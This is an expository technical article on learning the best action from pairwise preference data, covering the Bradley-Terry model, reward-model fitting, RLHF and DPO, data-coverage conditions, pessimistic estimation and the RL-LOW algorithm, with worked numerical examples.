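# Learning the Best Action from Pairwise Preferences: Large-Data Guarantees and Reward-Model-Based Learning

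## Pairwise comparisons, reward models and the task of picking the best action

Preference learning is a branch of statistics and machine learning that works from choices instead of measurements. People say which of two options is better, and a method combines many such answers to find the best option or to train a system that produces better ones. This approach suits cases where options differ in quality but are hard to score. Few people could say whether a summary of a news story deserves 6.8 or 7.3 out of ten, and two people who tried would probably use the scale differently, yet most readers can pick the better of two summaries. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) write in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that comparison data is attractive because people often find it far easier to express a preference than to assign a calibrated score.

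Zermelo introduced the standard statistical model of pairwise comparisons in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952, according to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which surveys the work since. In 2009 Yue and Joachims posed the "dueling bandits" problem, in which a learner chooses which two options to compare next, and applied it to search engines. Christiano and colleagues brought comparisons into deep reinforcement learning with *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). People compared short stretches of an agent's behavior, and their choices replaced the reward that the environment would normally supply. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train the first ChatGPT, grew out of that work.

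### One comparison and the Bradley-Terry model

A comparison record contains a state (the situation), two actions that could be taken in it, and a label marking the action somebody preferred. For a language model, the state is the prompt and each action is a whole response. The label does not record how strong the preference was.

Labels also conflict, since two people who see the same pair may choose differently. The Bradley-Terry model treats this disagreement as chance. It assumes that every action $a$ in a state $s$ has a score $r(s,a)$, also called its reward, and that the probability of preferring $a$ to $b$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

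$$P(a \succ b \mid s) = \frac{e^{r(s,a)}}{e^{r(s,a)}+e^{r(s,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(s,a)-r(s,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps a difference of zero to a probability of one half and a large positive difference to a probability close to one.

Suppose a state has three actions with true rewards 1.0, 0.6 and 0. The first action beats the second with probability $\sigma(0.4) = 0.599$ and the third with probability $\sigma(1.0) = 0.731$, and the second beats the third with probability $\sigma(0.6) = 0.646$. The best action therefore loses about 40% of its comparisons with the second-best. A single comparison is weak evidence, so any method for finding the best action has to average over many.

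The model is also restrictive. Written as log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the three probabilities become 0.4, 1.0 and 0.6. The middle number is the sum of the other two, so anyone who knows two of the probabilities can compute the third. In general, $n$ actions form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, but as Fang and colleagues point out, the model has only $n-1$ free parameters. For ten actions, it describes 45 pairs with nine numbers. Sparse data can be enough to estimate so few parameters, but the model can be wrong because real preferences may not fit this pattern.

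The formula does not specify why choices are random. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive it from differences among labelers. Each response has a fixed value, each labeler adds a personal bias to it and always picks the larger total, and the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, 0.599 means that about 60% of labelers always prefer the first action. The same formula follows if each labeler instead chooses at random, picking the first action about 60% of the time. The meaning of "best" differs between the two cases, because in the first case about 40% of labelers always prefer the other action.

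Real labelers often disagree. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to compare responses from language models, and found that two labelers agreed 72.6% of the time. In the three-action example, two independent labelers would agree about the first and second actions only 52% of the time ($0.599^2 + 0.401^2$). If every pair in the contractors' data had been equally hard, 72.6% agreement would imply a win probability of about 0.84, or a score difference of about 1.6. The real data surely mix obvious pairs with close ones, so these figures are only a rough guide to scale.

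### Fitting scores by maximum likelihood

Nobody observes the scores, so a method has to infer them. The usual way is maximum likelihood: choose the scores under which the observed records are most probable. If $w_i$ is the winner and $l_i$ the loser in record $i$, and the labels are independent, the log-likelihood is

$$\ell(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(s_i,w_i) - r(s_i,l_i)\big).$$

A reward model is a function fitted in this way, so that it gives a number to every state and action.

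Suppose the data contain one comparison for each pair of the three actions, and the better action won each time. Under the true rewards, the probability of these results is 0.599 × 0.731 × 0.646 = 0.283, a log-likelihood of −1.26. Three equal scores give a lower log-likelihood, −2.08. But doubling the true scores to 2.0, 1.2 and 0 gives a higher one, −0.76. When the better action wins every comparison, scaling up the scores always raises the likelihood, so there is no finite maximum. Fang and colleagues describe the general case, in which an action that wins all its comparisons gets an infinite estimated score. Adding a penalty on large scores to the likelihood keeps the solution finite. More data usually remove the problem. With 1,000 comparisons per pair and wins in the expected proportions (599, 731 and 646), the likelihood peaks almost exactly at the true differences of 0.4, 1.0 and 0.6.

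Pairwise comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to every score, which makes the rewards 11.0, 10.6 and 10.0, leaves each term of the log-likelihood unchanged because the 10 cancels in every subtraction. The same holds if each state gets its own constant, so comparisons within states cannot by themselves show whether the actions in one state are better than those in another. A score of 0.6 is meaningful only relative to the other scores in its state. Analysts pick a convention, such as making the scores sum to zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that responses written by their labelers scored zero on average. The ambiguity does not affect the choice of action, because adding the same constant to every score in a state does not change which action scores highest.

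### What counts as success

People collect comparisons for several purposes, some of which require more information than others. A reward function assigns a number to every action in every state. A full ranking keeps only the order of those numbers within a state, and the best action is the top of that order. A policy gives an action, or a probability for every action, in each state. Knowing the reward function is enough to work out the ranking and the best action, but the best action alone is not enough to recover the ranking or the reward function.

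Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, take the best action as their target and define error accordingly. The gap of an action is how far its true reward falls below that of the best action in the same state:

$$\Delta(s,a) = \max_{b} r(s,b) - r(s,a).$$

In the example the gaps are 0, 0.4 and 1.0. If a method outputs the action $\hat a(s)$ for each state, its simple regret is the average gap of its choices,

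$$R_n = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\Delta(s,\hat a(s))\big],$$

where the average runs over the states that the method will face. It is "simple" because it counts only the final choice. Work on dueling bandits often adds up losses over the whole course of learning instead, which matters when each comparison inflicts a poor option on somebody.

A method is consistent if its expected simple regret goes to zero as the number of comparisons $n$ grows without limit. In the example, a method that picks a wrong action with probability $p$ has an expected regret between $0.4p$ and $p$, so consistency amounts to the chance of a wrong pick going to zero. The same is true whenever the states and actions are finite in number and each state has a single best action. Consistency does not require the estimated scores to approach the true ones, and the two kinds of accuracy can come apart in either direction:

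| Estimated scores for the three actions | Predicted chance that the first beats the second | Ranking | Action chosen | Simple regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.6, 0 (the truth) | 0.599 | right | first | 0 |
| 11.0, 10.6, 10.0 | 0.599 | right | first | 0 |
| 5.0, 0.1, 0 | 0.993 | right | first | 0 |
| 1.0, 0, 0.6 | 0.731 | wrong | first | 0 |
| 0.79, 0.81, 0 | 0.495 | wrong | second | 0.4 |

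The scores 5.0, 0.1 and 0 lead to the right action even though they give a nearly certain win where the true odds are close to even, while the scores 0.79, 0.81 and 0 are much nearer the truth but lead to the wrong action. Sun and colleagues build on this fact to argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. The Bradley-Terry model is therefore one option among several, and they propose ordinary binary classifiers as an alternative. Their argument is sound when the final step takes the highest-scoring response, but it is weaker for RLHF as usually practiced, where the size of the score differences also matters.

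### RLHF in three steps

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT from the language model GPT-3 in three stages that later work treats as standard. The first was supervised training, in which the model learned to imitate good responses that labelers had written to about 13,000 prompts. The second was building the reward model. For each of 33,000 prompts, a labeler ranked four to nine responses, giving 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons, and the team fitted a network to these comparisons using the Bradley-Terry likelihood. The third was training the policy. The language model generated responses to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

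That last step has a brake. Write $\hat r$ for the learned reward and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference policy, the model as it stood after supervised training. The training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(s,a)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

over policies $\pi$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The reward model has learned from responses like those of the reference policy, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the region where its scores are accurate.

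Because of the penalty, the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective does not always pick the best action. If the reference policy picks each of the three actions equally often and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy under the true rewards gives the first action a probability of 0.49 and has an average regret of 0.31. Under the distorted scores 5.0, 0.1 and 0, it gives the first action a probability of 0.99. Errors that don't change which action scores highest can therefore change a trained policy a lot, though in this example they happen to improve it.

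A reward model's accuracy on held-out labels is also hard to interpret, because noise in the labels limits how high it can be. In the three-action example, even a perfect reward model would predict only 66% of labels if all three pairs were equally common. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted about 72% of the choices of labelers like those they had learned from, and that figure alone does not show that the models were poor.

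Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its loss has the form of the Bradley-Terry likelihood.

RLHF is now only one part of a language model's training after its initial training on text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it alongside supervised training and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. RLHF remains the part that deals with qualities that can't be checked automatically.

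### Prompts as states, responses as actions

In general reinforcement learning, an action changes the state, so the learner must plan ahead. Lambert notes that in the usual RLHF setup, the prompt comes from a dataset, the whole response counts as a single action, and the response does not determine the next prompt. This one-step problem is a contextual bandit, and Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) start their analysis of RLHF with it in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They fit a reward model, take the highest-scoring action in each state, and measure the loss in true reward, which is again simple regret. A theorem about picking the best action from comparisons therefore applies to language models, at least in form.

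The example has three actions, whereas a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has around $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. Sun and colleagues contrast two uses of the Bradley-Terry model, ranking chatbots and reward modeling. A public leaderboard compared 130 chatbots using more than 1.7 million votes, so each chatbot's score is based on thousands of comparisons. In reward modeling, a given response typically appears in only one comparison, which is too little data to estimate a separate score for each response, so the reward model has to share information between responses through their features. Chen and Tan, like Zhu and colleagues, assume the simplest version, in which the reward is a linear function of known features, $r(s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \theta\rangle$, and only the weights $\theta$ are unknown. Practical systems use large neural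 networks.

### Three meanings of "without a reward model"

A method may work "without a reward model" in three senses, and a guarantee for one need not carry over to another.

The most radical approach assumes no underlying reward and takes the win probabilities as they are. This allows for cycles such as rock-paper-scissors, which no set of scores can reproduce. But gap and simple regret both refer to a true reward, so "best" needs a new definition. One candidate, which Rafailov and colleagues mention from the work on dueling bandits, is the von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half the time on average against any other policy. *InstructionCP* (2024) places identity preference optimization (IPO), a language-model method related to DPO, among the approaches that assume no reward.

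A method may instead assume a reward without fitting a separate model of it, as DPO does. DPO's derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model. The trained policy, compared with the reference policy, defines an implicit reward, which is why Rafailov and colleagues subtitled their paper *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. If the Bradley-Terry assumption fails, leaving out the separate reward network does not fix the problem.

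Finally, the phrase may describe only the output. The algorithm of Chen and Tan returns one action for each state and no scores, so its user never sees a reward. It is still not reward-free, because it assumes a linear reward and estimates reward differences between actions, and its guarantee depends on both.

### Fixed data and chosen comparisons

Settings also differ in who chooses which actions to compare. In a dueling bandit, the learner chooses. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) describes rounds in which the learner selects a pair and then sees the winner. This lets the learner focus on the comparisons it is still unsure about. In the three-action example, after a few hundred comparisons it would be fairly sure that the third action is not the best, and it could use all the remaining comparisons to decide between the first and second, which are close.

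In the offline setting, the dataset is fixed and somebody else has already chosen the pairs. If most of the records involve the third action, the method cannot change that. Some arrangements mix fixed and new data. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) analyzes a learner that starts from a fixed set of preferences and then continues with rounds of its own. Ouyang and colleagues note that the last two steps of RLHF can be repeated, with new comparisons collected on the latest policy each time, though most of the comparisons in their project came from the supervised models.

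In the fixed-dataset setting, Chen and Tan model "more data" by letting the number of records $n$ grow while each pair's share of the data stays the same. A pair with a share of zero never appears, however large $n$ becomes, so whether a method can be consistent at all depends on which pairs the data contain.

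## Which comparisons the data must contain

Suppose a state has four actions, A, B, C and D, with true rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.8 and 0. People compare A only with B, and C only with D. With enough comparisons, we can estimate from the win rates that A is 0.4 better than B and C is 0.8 better than D, but no comparison links one pair to the other. If C and D were each worth 0.4 more, the win probabilities within both pairs would stay the same, but C would be the best action instead of A. More comparisons of the same two pairs would therefore make the estimated differences more precise without determining which action is best.

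When every action has its own separate score, the data are sufficient if the graph of comparisons is connected. This graph has a point for each action and a line between any two actions that people have compared, and it is connected if a path leads from every action to every other. Adding up the reward differences along a path gives the difference between the actions at its ends. In the example, comparing B with C would connect the graph, and A's lead over C could then be calculated without anyone comparing the two. Nine well-chosen pairs are enough to connect ten actions. Zhu and colleagues identify connectivity as what their estimation guarantee needs in the one-state case.

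Adding differences along a path is valid only if the Bradley-Terry model holds, because that model makes log-odds additive. Each state also needs its own connected graph. In language-model data, most responses appear in only one comparison, so the graph would be disconnected if each response had its own score.

### The condition for linear rewards

Shared features can make up for missing comparisons. If the reward is linear in the features with weights $\theta$, comparing $a$ with $b$ reveals the inner product of $\theta$ with the difference $\phi(s,a)-\phi(s,b)$. The inner product of $\theta$ with any linear combination of such differences is then also known.

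Suppose each of the four actions has two features, accuracy and brevity, with A = (2, 1), B = (1, 1), C = (1, 3) and D = (1, 2). Then A − B = (1, 0) and C − D = (0, 1), so A − C = (1, −2) = (A − B) − 2(C − D). If A beats B with log-odds of 0.4 and C beats D with log-odds of 0.1, A's reward must exceed C's by 0.4 − 2(0.1) = 0.2. The shared features make it possible to compare A with C even though the graph is still disconnected. This would not be possible if D were (0, 3), because both pairs would then differ only in accuracy, and the data would contain no information about the weight on brevity.

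Chen and Tan state the general condition. For every state $s$ and every two actions $a$ and $b$,

$$\phi(s,a)-\phi(s,b) \in \mathrm{span}\{\phi(s',a')-\phi(s',b') : \text{the data compare } a' \text{ with } b' \text{ in } s'\}.$$

The span is the set of all weighted sums of the feature differences between the compared pairs. Comparisons in one state can help in another because the reward model uses the same weights in every state. The condition does not involve the labels, so anyone who knows the features can check a planned set of pairs before collecting any labels.

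Chen and Tan also prove that no algorithm can succeed in general without this condition. If a problem violates it, the difference between the best action $a^*$ and some action $b$ lies outside the span. Some vector $z$ is then orthogonal to every compared difference but not to the one between $a^*$ and $b$. Adding $z$ to $\theta$ leaves all the win probabilities in the data unchanged. If $z$ is scaled correctly, adding it also reverses the reward difference between $a^*$ and $b$, so if $a^*$ was better by 0.2, it is now worse by 0.2.

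Both reward vectors produce data with exactly the same distribution, so an algorithm picks each action with the same probability in both cases. No action is best in both, so the sum of the two expected regrets stays above some positive number, however large $n$ becomes. In the example with separate scores, the two reward vectors are (1.0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) and (1.0, 0.6, 1.2, 0.4). Choosing A gives regret 0 under the first and 0.2 under the second, and choosing C does the reverse. B and D give more regret under both. Any algorithm's expected regret, averaged over the two cases, is therefore at least 0.1.

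An algorithm can still succeed on some of these problems. For example, a rule that always picks A has no regret when A is best. Outside knowledge can also help, because the proof relies on altered rewards that can be any size. If all rewards are known to lie between 0 and 1, and C's reward is 1 higher than D's, then C must have reward 1 and no action can be better, even if no comparison links the pairs.

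When the condition holds, consistency is possible, and for a fixed problem the regret of Chen and Tan's algorithm falls exponentially with $n$. Large preference datasets probably satisfy the condition, at least if the features are fixed. With 5,000 features, 5,000 linearly independent differences are enough to span the feature space. The 33,000 InstructGPT rankings give at least three independent differences each, or about 99,000 in total. The more serious problem is that some important differences may be rare in the data.

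### One comparison that decides everything

Zhu and colleagues bound the error of maximum likelihood under the linear model. Let $x_i$ be the feature difference between the two actions in record $i$, and let $\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate $\hat\theta$ satisfies

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta\|_{\Sigma} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}, \qquad \|v\|_{\Sigma}^2 = v^\top\Sigma v = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \langle v, x_i\rangle^2,$$

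where $d$ is the number of features and $C$ is a constant. (When $\Sigma$ is not invertible, they add a small regularization term.) The number $\gamma$ is the slope of the logistic function at the largest reward that their assumptions allow. The slope matters because a win probability close to one barely changes when the score difference changes, so lopsided comparisons are a poor way to measure it. If the largest reward is 5 instead of 1, the bound requires about 870 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy.

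The norm on the left is the root-mean-square error of the estimated reward differences over the pairs in the dataset. It weights each pair by its share of the records, so a large error on a rare pair has little effect. If a pair appears once in 10,000 records and its estimated reward difference is off by 1, that error contributes only 0.01 to the norm. The contribution of a pair that appears once shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, the same rate as the bound, so the bound can go to zero while the error on that pair stays the same.

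Zhu and colleagues construct a four-action problem that shows how much harm this can do. The weights are $\theta = (-1, 0.1, 0.9)$, and the third weight has no effect because every action's third feature is zero.

| Action | Features | True reward | Comparisons in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | $n-1$, all with $a_2$ |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | $n-1$ with $a_1$, one with $a_3$ |
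| $a_3$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | one, with $a_2$ |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

The data satisfy the span condition. Although the best action, $a_4$, never appears in the data, they contain plenty of information about it. It differs from $a_3$ by (0, 1, 0), which is also how $a_1$ differs from $a_2$, so $n-1$ records give information about that difference. But only one record gives information about whether $a_1$ and $a_2$ are better or worse than $a_3$ and $a_4$.

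In that record, the worse action, $a_2$, wins with probability $\sigma(-1) = 0.269$. If it does, the likelihood keeps rising as the first weight increases, so maximum likelihood sets this weight to its assumed upper limit. Either $a_1$ or $a_2$ then scores highest, and the greedy choice, which takes the highest-scoring action, loses at least 1.0.

Zhu and colleagues derive from this an expected loss of at least 0.1 at every sample size above 1. Their figure is cautious because it multiplies 0.26 by a further 0.5 to allow for noise in the other comparisons. For large $n$ that noise hardly matters, and the expected loss approaches 0.27. The written argument covers $n$ above 500, but smaller samples are no safer because the decisive comparison is just as likely to go wrong.

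### Fixed shares and shrinking shares

The sampling design in this example changes with the sample size. The theorem's wording, "a sampling distribution such that for any n > 1", suggests a single design, but in the proof the comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$ makes up a share $1/n$ of the data. That share is 1% of the records at $n = 100$ and 0.01% at $n = 10{,}000$. Both amount to one record on average, so a larger sample doesn't add information about that pair.

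Chen and Tan hold each pair's share of the data fixed, so the problem with the same four actions disappears as the data grows. Suppose comparisons of $a_2$ with $a_3$ always make up 1% of the records. With 100 records there is one such comparison, and the chance that it favors the wrong action is 27%. With 1,000 records there are ten, and the chance that the wrong action wins most of them is about 6.5%, counting half the ties as wins for the wrong action. With 10,000 records there are a hundred, and the chance is below one in 100,000.

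The estimation bound leads to the same conclusion. If a pair has share $p$, an error of size $e$ on its reward difference contributes at least $e\sqrt p$ to the norm. The norm is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt n$, so the error is at most that constant divided by $\sqrt{np}$, where $np$ is the number of times people compared the pair. If $p$ stays fixed as $n$ grows, the error goes to zero and the greedy choice from maximum likelihood is consistent, but if $p = 1/n$, then $np$ stays at 1 and the bound never improves.

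So the two results do not conflict, because "for every" and "there exists" come in a different order:

- With fixed shares, for every problem that meets the span condition and every tolerance, there exists a sample size beyond which the expected regret stays below the tolerance.
- In the example of Zhu and colleagues, for every sample size there exists a dataset design under which greedy maximum likelihood loses at least 0.1 in expectation.

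The sample size that the fixed-share guarantee requires grows without limit as a decisive comparison's share of the data shrinks, so no single number of comparisons is enough for all problems. The guarantee alone therefore doesn't establish that a dataset of 50,000 records is large enough.

Real preference datasets fit the fixed-share assumption rather poorly. A company that doubles its data usually adds new prompts and responses instead of repeating the old pairs in the same proportions. Each addition can introduce new rare contrasts, while the old ones gain data only from new comparisons that share their features.

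Data collectors can help with this problem by choosing suitable pairs. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that the greedy choice can work under three conditions when people compare single actions. First, one action in each pair should come from a source that includes the best action, and the other from a source that gives every action some chance of appearing. Second, the data must include the states that the best policy would visit. Third, near-ties between the best action and its rivals must be rare. Collectors can control which actions appear more easily than they can control which states appear.

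### Choosing by the worst plausible reward

To handle gaps in a fixed dataset, Zhu and colleagues propose pessimistic maximum likelihood, which lowers an action's score when the data contain little information about it. The method builds a confidence set of all weight vectors within a distance $f$ of the ordinary estimate $\hat\theta$, measured in the data-weighted norm. The radius $f$ is the error bound given above, so the set contains the true weights with probability at least $1-\delta$. The set is narrower in directions with more comparisons.

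For each action, the method then finds the lowest reward that any weight vector in the set assigns to it. With a single state, this worst-case value has a closed form:

$$\langle\hat\theta,\ \phi(a)-v\rangle \;-\; f\,\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\phi(a)-v)\big\|.$$

The left-hand term is the estimated reward, and the right-hand term is a penalty for uncertainty. The vector $v$ is a reference point, needed because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Without it, the reward of one action could look completely uncertain even when the difference between its reward and another action's is well known. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as $v$. The method then chooses the action with the highest worst-case value. With several states, it chooses a policy in the same way, using each policy's average features.

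Suppose that in the four-action problem with $n = 10{,}000$, the one decisive comparison has gone the wrong way and the others have come out in the expected proportions. Let $a_3$ be the reference point and, for illustration, let $f = 4/\sqrt n = 0.04$.

| Action | True reward | Estimated reward | Penalty | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | −0.9 | 1.46 | 4.00 | −2.54 |
| $a_2$ | −1.0 | 1.36 | 4.00 | −2.64 |
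| $a_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_4$ | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The greedy method chooses $a_1$ and loses 1.0, while the pessimistic method correctly chooses $a_4$. With a smaller sample, the pessimistic method can miss the best action. At $n = 100$, the penalty on $a_4$ would be 0.40, its worst-case value would fall below zero, and the method would choose $a_3$ instead, losing 0.1.

If the true weights lie in the confidence set, every action's true reward is at least its worst-case value. The chosen action's worst-case value is at least as high as the best action's, which is below the best action's true reward by at most twice the best action's penalty. The loss from choosing this action instead of the best one is therefore also at most twice that penalty. Large errors about other actions do no harm as long as the penalty reflects them.

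Zhu and colleagues obtain a loss of order $1/\sqrt n$ when the data cover the best policy well enough that $\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\phi - v)\|$ stays bounded, where $\phi$ is that policy's average feature vector. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case over problems with a given level of coverage. Faster rates are possible for a fixed problem because its gaps do not shrink as $n$ grows.

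They tested both methods in a simulation of the same four-action problem, with $n$ from 10 to 500 and 100 repetitions at each size. As $n$ grew, the estimation error in the data-weighted norm fell, but the greedy policy did not improve. The pessimistic policy's loss fell toward zero. Since they designed the problem to make the greedy choice fail, the simulation confirms the mechanism at modest sample sizes but does not show how often real data have this structure.

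### Pessimism beyond linear rewards

The closed form above depends on linear rewards. Zhan and colleagues extend the idea to any class of reward functions, including neural networks. Their confidence set contains every reward function in the class whose log-likelihood is close to the maximum. They score each policy by its smallest lead in expected reward over a reference distribution, across all reward functions in the set, and choose the policy with the highest score. If the reference distribution generated the data, the chosen policy is guaranteed to do at least about as well as the data source.

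As in the linear case, the data have to cover only the policy that the method is compared against. However, the class of reward functions must contain the true one, and searching over policies and reward functions is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues suggest a relaxed version for practical use.

They also prove that this coverage is necessary, and it is hard to achieve when people compare long sequences of actions. Suppose that at each of 100 steps the target policy is twice as likely as the data source to take a particular action. The whole sequence is then $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, times as likely under the target policy. The data covers each step well but will almost never contain the whole sequence. Zhan and colleagues show that step-by-step coverage is not enough to guarantee learning from comparisons of whole sequences, even if the true reward is a sum of rewards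 for single steps. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still assumes coverage of whole sequences and cites this lower bound as the reason.

### The KL penalty as a rough substitute

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be possible to implement their algorithm directly when the reward is a neural network. As a practical alternative, they point to the KL penalty that Ouyang and colleagues used, which keeps the policy near the reference policy and so also discourages choices that the data do not support.

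The KL penalty is a crude substitute because it measures distance from the reference policy instead of uncertainty about the reward. In the four-action problem, the data are very informative about $a_4$. But if the compared actions had come from the reference policy, that policy would give $a_4$ probability zero, and the KL penalty for choosing it would be infinite. The penalty can thus rule out an action whose quality is well known.

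It can also be too weak. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four actions. In the version with 100 comparisons, the reference policy picks a familiar action, worth 0.5, half the time and a poor action, worth 0, 49% of the time. It picks each of two rare actions 0.5% of the time; one is worth 1 and the other 0. The learner knows all this except which rare action is the good one. There is a 13% chance that neither rare action appears in the data, and the fitted reward may then favor the wrong one.

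With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective under this mistaken reward gives the worthless rare action a probability of 60%. It earns 0.30 less than a policy that always takes the familiar action. A larger $\beta$ lowers the rare action's probability but leaves more probability on the poor one, and even with the best $\beta$ the policy loses about 0.08.

The weakness comes from the logarithm in the KL divergence. When the probability of an action rises from 0.5% to 60%, the ratio to the reference policy is about 119, but the KL divergence includes only its logarithm, 4.8. Huang and colleagues show that the potential error in the learned reward depends on the ratio itself, as measured by the chi-squared divergence. They add this divergence to the penalty, which requires only a small change to the DPO loss. In the example, the worthless action then gets a probability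 of 3% with the same mistaken reward and the same $\beta$, and the loss falls to 0.03. Their method has a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the policy it is compared with. They also construct a more elaborate example in which the KL penalty cannot achieve such a guarantee with any choice of $\beta$.

The conclusion is different if the penalized objective is itself the goal, rather than a means of finding the best action. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that plain maximum likelihood is then enough, without a confidence set. For a fixed dataset that covers a single suitable policy, the number of comparisons needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum grows only like $1/\varepsilon$. "Greedy" here means using the estimated reward unadjusted in the penalized objective, which still gives a policy that spreads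 its probability over many actions.

The proof relies on the fact that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy's probability for any action is within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of the reference policy's. That factor is 2.7 for $\beta = 1$ but about 22,000 for $\beta = 0.1$. The guarantee is therefore strong when the policy must stay near the reference policy, and weak when $\beta$ is small enough for the policy to concentrate on the best action.

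## An algorithm for the best action and how fast its error falls

When the data satisfy the span condition and every pair keeps its share, some method can find the best action in every state. Chen and Tan built such a method, RL-LOW ("reinforcement learning with locally optimal weights"), and proved how fast its regret falls. They published it at AAAI in March 2026. RL-LOW assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a linear reward, and a known number $L$ such that every reward lies between $-L$ and $L$.

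### From win rates to a chosen action

The algorithm has five steps:

1. For each pair of actions that people compared in a state, compute how often each action won.
2. Clip extreme win rates. Two rewards between $-L$ and $L$ differ by at most $2L$, so every true win probability lies between $\sigma(-2L)$ and $\sigma(2L)$. For $L=1$ these limits are 0.119 and 0.881, and a win rate outside them moves to the nearer limit.
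3. Turn each clipped win rate into log-odds, which estimate the reward difference between the two actions.
4. For any two actions in a state, estimate the reward difference as a weighted sum of these log-odds.
5. In each state, return the action whose estimated lead over every other action is at least zero.

Clipping keeps the estimates finite: if one action wins all its comparisons with another, the clipped log-odds are just $2L$.

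The name of the algorithm comes from the fourth step. Let $x_j$ be the feature difference of the $j$-th compared pair and $N_j$ that pair's share of the data. To compare $a$ with $b$, RL-LOW needs weights $u_j$ that satisfy

$$\phi(s,a)-\phi(s,b)=\sum_j u_j x_j .$$

The span condition guarantees that at least one such set of weights exists, and usually there are many. RL-LOW uses the set that minimizes $\sum_j u_j^2/N_j$. The estimated log-odds of a pair have variance roughly $1/(nN_j)$, up to a constant, so this choice makes the estimate as precise as possible. The weights are "locally" optimal because each pair of actions gets its own set.

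Suppose people compare each pair of the three actions with true rewards 1.0, 0.6 and 0 100 times. By bad luck, the first action beats the second only 48 times. It beats the third 75 times, and the second beats the third 63 times. The log-odds are −0.08, 1.10 and 0.53. The direct comparisons alone make the second action look better than the first. The comparisons with the third action give an indirect estimate of the same reward difference, 1.10 − 0.53 = 0.57. This estimate contains the noise of two pairs, so the best weights are two thirds for the direct estimate and one third for the indirect one. The combined estimate of the first action's advantage over the second is 0.14, so RL-LOW correctly returns the first action.

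In the same data, the second action leads the third by 0.75, and the first leads the third by 0.88, which equals 0.14 plus 0.75 apart from rounding. Chen and Tan prove that the estimates always add up in this way, so they never form a cycle, and some action always passes the test in the fifth step.

The estimates add up because they all come from a single vector. If $\hat\ell_j$ is the clipped log-odds of pair $j$, then Chen and Tan's formulas give

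$$\hat\theta = V^{-1}\sum_j N_j\,\hat\ell_j\,x_j, \qquad V=\sum_j N_j\,x_jx_j^\top,$$

and every estimated difference equals $\langle\phi(s,a)-\phi(s,b),\hat\theta\rangle$. (If the compared differences don't span the whole feature space, the calculation takes place within their span.) This is the textbook formula for weighted least squares: a linear regression of the log-odds on the feature differences, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. So $\langle\phi(s,a),\hat\theta\rangle$ is a reward model in all but name. RL-LOW differs from RLHF in its output and in what researchers have proved about it, but both depend on a reward.

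Computing the vector takes on the order of $nd^2+d^3$ operations for $d$ features, which is little computation when $d$ is a few thousand. Scoring ten actions also takes little computation, but scoring all $10^{470}$ possible responses of a language model is impossible, so RL-LOW would still need a way to search for a high-scoring response.

### What makes a problem hard

A wrong action is hard to rule out if its reward is close to the best one or if the data say little about the difference. Chen and Tan combine the two. For an action $a$ that is not the best in state $s$, let $\gamma(s,a)$ be the minimized sum $\sum_j u_j^2/N_j$ for comparing $a$ with the best action. The hardness of the whole problem is

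$$H=\max_{s,\;a\neq a^*(s)}\frac{\gamma(s,a)}{\Delta(s,a)^2},$$

where $a^*(s)$ is the best action in state $s$. Only the worst case counts, so one close rival in one state can determine $H$.

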